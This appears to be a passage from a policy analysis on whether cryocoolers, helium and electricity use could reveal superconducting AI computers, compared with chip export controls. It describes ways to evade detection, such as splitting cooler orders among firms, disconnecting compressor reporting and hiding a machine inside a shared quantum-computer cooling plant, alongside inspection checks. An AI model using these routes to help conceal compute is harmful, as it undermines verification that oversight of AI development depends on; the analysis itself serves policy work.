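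A bulk order for cryocoolers would stand out if it came from one buyer without hospital customers. *The Supply Chain Chokepoints in Quantum* (Narang and Levine, 2025) reports that Bluefors has shipped 15,000 cryocoolers, so an order for 371 would be about 2.5% of that total. A builder could hide such a purchase by splitting it among several companies. Some new compressors report faults to the manufacturer over a network, which could also reveal where they are, but the owner can disconnect them.

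Tracking helium purchases would reveal very little about superconducting data centers. The first fill for a 1-kilowatt machine takes less than a third of a shipping container of helium, and a university or a hospital supplier could buy that much without attracting attention. A well-run plant needs little more after that, so tracking repeat purchases would mostly find badly run plants.

Electricity use is a weaker sign of a superconducting data center than of an ordinary AI data center, and the more electricity the machine saves, the harder it would be to find this way. By imec's estimate, a helium plant for a full 20-exaFLOPS machine would draw 0.25 to 0.45 megawatts, as much as a large office building can use, compared with 14 megawatts for the equivalent H100s. If the circuits and memory links gave off 12.5 kilowatts, the plant would draw 3 to 6 megawatts, similar to a small data center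 or a factory. A machine with 500 GM coolers would draw nearly 4 megawatts even by imec's figures.

Inspectors who could visit a site would have better evidence:

- Most large accelerators have long tunnels and radiation shielding, and many need cooling at about 2 K. Superconducting logic has no reason to run that cold.
- Fusion experiments have large magnet coils and heavy power supplies.
- Computers with superconducting qubits need dilution refrigerators and helium-3, which superconducting logic does not.
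- Photonic quantum computers such as PsiQuantum's are the hardest to tell apart, because they use the same kind of plant at about the same temperature. An inspector would have to look at the chips, or for hundreds of terabytes of ordinary memory at 77 K beside them.

A superconducting computer could also share a cooling plant with a legitimate project. If a quantum computer used 3 kilowatts of a 4-kilowatt plant, the rest would be enough for one of imec's machines. Inspectors could catch this by comparing the plant's total cooling with the heat from the equipment its owner declared. A flow meter on the supply pipe would easily detect the extra helium needed to remove an undeclared kilowatt of heat. This check needs the owner's cooperation, so it would work better under an international agreement than in a search for secret machines.

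### How advanced chips compare

Advanced AI chips pass the five tests much more clearly. Fishman puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market above 85%, and Camba estimates that American and allied companies control about 90% of the world's chipmaking equipment. Chips are also specific to computing, so withholding them does not endanger hospitals.

Smugglers get around even the controls on advanced processors. Camba cites a median estimate of 140,000 advanced processors smuggled into China in 2024, or 6% to 10% of the country's AI computing capacity. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concludes that American controls have delayed China's development of advanced AI but not stopped it. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended license requirements to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to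 Chinese companies. It also added them for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. A rule on coolers would need similar extensions, because a Chinese company could rent time on a superconducting machine in another country.

Cooling capacity is also a poor measure of computing power. By imec's estimate, 1 kilowatt of cooling supports 20 exaFLOPS, but if the arithmetic in a machine of that size gave off 10 kilowatts, the same cooling would support only 2 exaFLOPS. Better circuits could do more computing with the same cooling, so a limit on watts would become less effective as the technology improved. Export rules for chips can instead limit performance, and regulators can update those limits with each generation.

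Chip buyers also have to keep buying, because a processor is outdated within a few years. Camba argues that revenue from each generation helps American companies develop the next. A helium plant can run for decades, and there is a physical limit to how efficient it can become. The best large plants already reach about 30% of the Carnot efficiency, so even a perfect refrigerator would still need about a third as much electricity. A Chinese plant with half the efficiency of a European one could cool the same computer, but with a higher electricity bill.
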